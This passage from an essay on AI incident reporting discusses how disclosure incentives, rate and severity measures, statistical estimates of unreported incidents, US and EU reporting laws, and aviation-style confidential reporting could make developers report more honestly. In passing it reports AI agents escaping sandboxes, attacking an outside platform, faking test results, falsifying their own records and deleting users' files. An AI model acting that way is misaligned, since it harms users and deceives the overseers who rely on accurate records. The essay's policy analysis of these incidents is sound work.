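The suit doesn't simply punish honesty, because if the allegations are true, OpenAI is in trouble partly for what it withheld. A company also can't expect to be excused for harm because it confessed. Regulators can reduce the penalty, without dropping it, when a company discloses a failure promptly and fully, so that companies are still better off reporting failures than waiting to be caught.

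The public sees only the incidents that are reported. Suppose two developers each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One reports all of them and the other reports two. Anyone who judges by the number of reports will think the honest developer is ten times as dangerous. If its customers leave for the other company, both developers have a reason to report fewer incidents the following year.

Good monitoring has the same effect, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. When OpenAI first disclosed the attack, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not reported anything similar. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that this didn't mean nothing had happened. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's disclosure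 may have made theirs easier, since admitting a problem is probably less damaging for the second or third company than for the first.

### Making reports comparable

Part of the remedy is to publish how much people use each system. Suppose one developer reports 40 incidents in 2 billion tasks and another reports 10 in 100 million. The first has four times as many incidents but a fifth of the rate, 0.02 per million tasks against 0.1. A task that takes an agent all day offers many more chances to fail than a one-line answer, so hours of work or number of actions may be a fairer measure for agents.

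Reports also need severity classes, so that 50 blocked escape attempts don't look worse than one successful attack on a hospital. The classes can expose poor reporting. If serious incidents usually follow many near misses, a company that reports three serious incidents and no near misses probably isn't looking for near misses. Companies have a reason to choose the milder class for their own incidents, so an outsider should check a sample of the classifications.

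Neither measure reveals incidents that a company leaves out. Auditors can estimate those with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents, and auditors who search its logs independently find 20, of which 10 are among the 40. The company has reported half of what the auditors found, so if that share is typical, there were about 80 incidents in all:

estimated total = 40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

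The estimate is probably too low, because an incident that is hard for auditors to find is likely to be hard for the company to find too. The estimate also requires access to the logs, which companies currently give only to evaluators they choose.

METR has proposed that developers track incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review thorough investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. California alleges more than 80 involving OpenAI alone. The two counts may use different definitions, but the difference suggests that public lists miss many incidents.

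### What the law requires

Requiring all companies to report incidents would help because none could then look safer than its rivals just by staying silent. Several governments now require this of developers of the most advanced models.

| Place | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the urgent cases | A yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027 |
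| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from that office |
| European Union | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication of individual reports |

An EU code of practice that developers can choose to sign sets more precise deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for some other serious harms. A separate EU duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, won't apply until December 2027.

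Short deadlines are of little use if the definition of an incident is too narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why California's law arguably didn't apply to the Hugging Face attack. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if all of these conditions hold:

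1. The model used deceptive techniques against the developer.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The way it did so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They were also unsure about the first, since in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. This finding makes the first condition easier to meet, but it came out only because OpenAI had let investigators in.

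On 10 August, a state emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. METR published its findings 16 days later. Under the law, a developer or regulator therefore has to know the facts that a report is supposed to bring out before they can tell whether one is required. It would make more sense to require a short notice whenever a model escapes its controls or reaches an outsider's systems, and to decide afterwards how serious the incident was.

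Even a required report may contain very little. Under the California statute published by Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators investigate and set more detailed requirements. They would also allow longer deadlines when an immediate report would distract staff from stopping the damage.

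There are no official figures yet on how many incidents companies have reported. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the systems are safe, that the definition of an incident is narrow, or that companies aren't reporting.

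OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight on 18 November.

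### Confidential reports

Aviation has a well-tested way to encourage honest reporting. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before publishing reports in a database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

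NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the aviation regulator, which could suspend their licences. This arrangement makes D very small, so even a mistake that is unlikely to be discovered is worth reporting. It also produces information about near misses, which are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for AI, in which companies can combine and anonymize their reports. But anonymity is harder to preserve among a handful of frontier developers than among thousands of pilots. If a report describes agents that broke into a model-sharing platform, readers will soon work out which company made them. Individual engineers would be easier to protect, so a neutral body might do better to collect reports from them than from their employers.

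The stronger objection is that confidentiality can hide information the public needs. Passengers don't need the name of a pilot who misheard an instruction, because knowing it wouldn't make their next flight safer, but someone choosing an AI agent needs to know which one deletes files. Confidential reports also don't help people judge how much to trust a particular company, and a company could use the system to hide an embarrassing pattern.

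Aviation deals with part of this objection by treating accidents differently. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them and publishes its findings, including the names of the airline and the manufacturer. AI regulators could similarly keep a near miss anonymous if it harmed nobody and the developer has repaired the cause. An incident that harmed outsiders should become public under the company's name, with a delay only for details that would help an attacker.

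An unrepaired fault should also become public if users can protect themselves from it, even if it has done no harm so far. A confidential report about the 48,218 deleted files would let other developers test their agents on folders full of links. But Claude Code's users would have no reason to check their backups unless they knew the report was about their agent.
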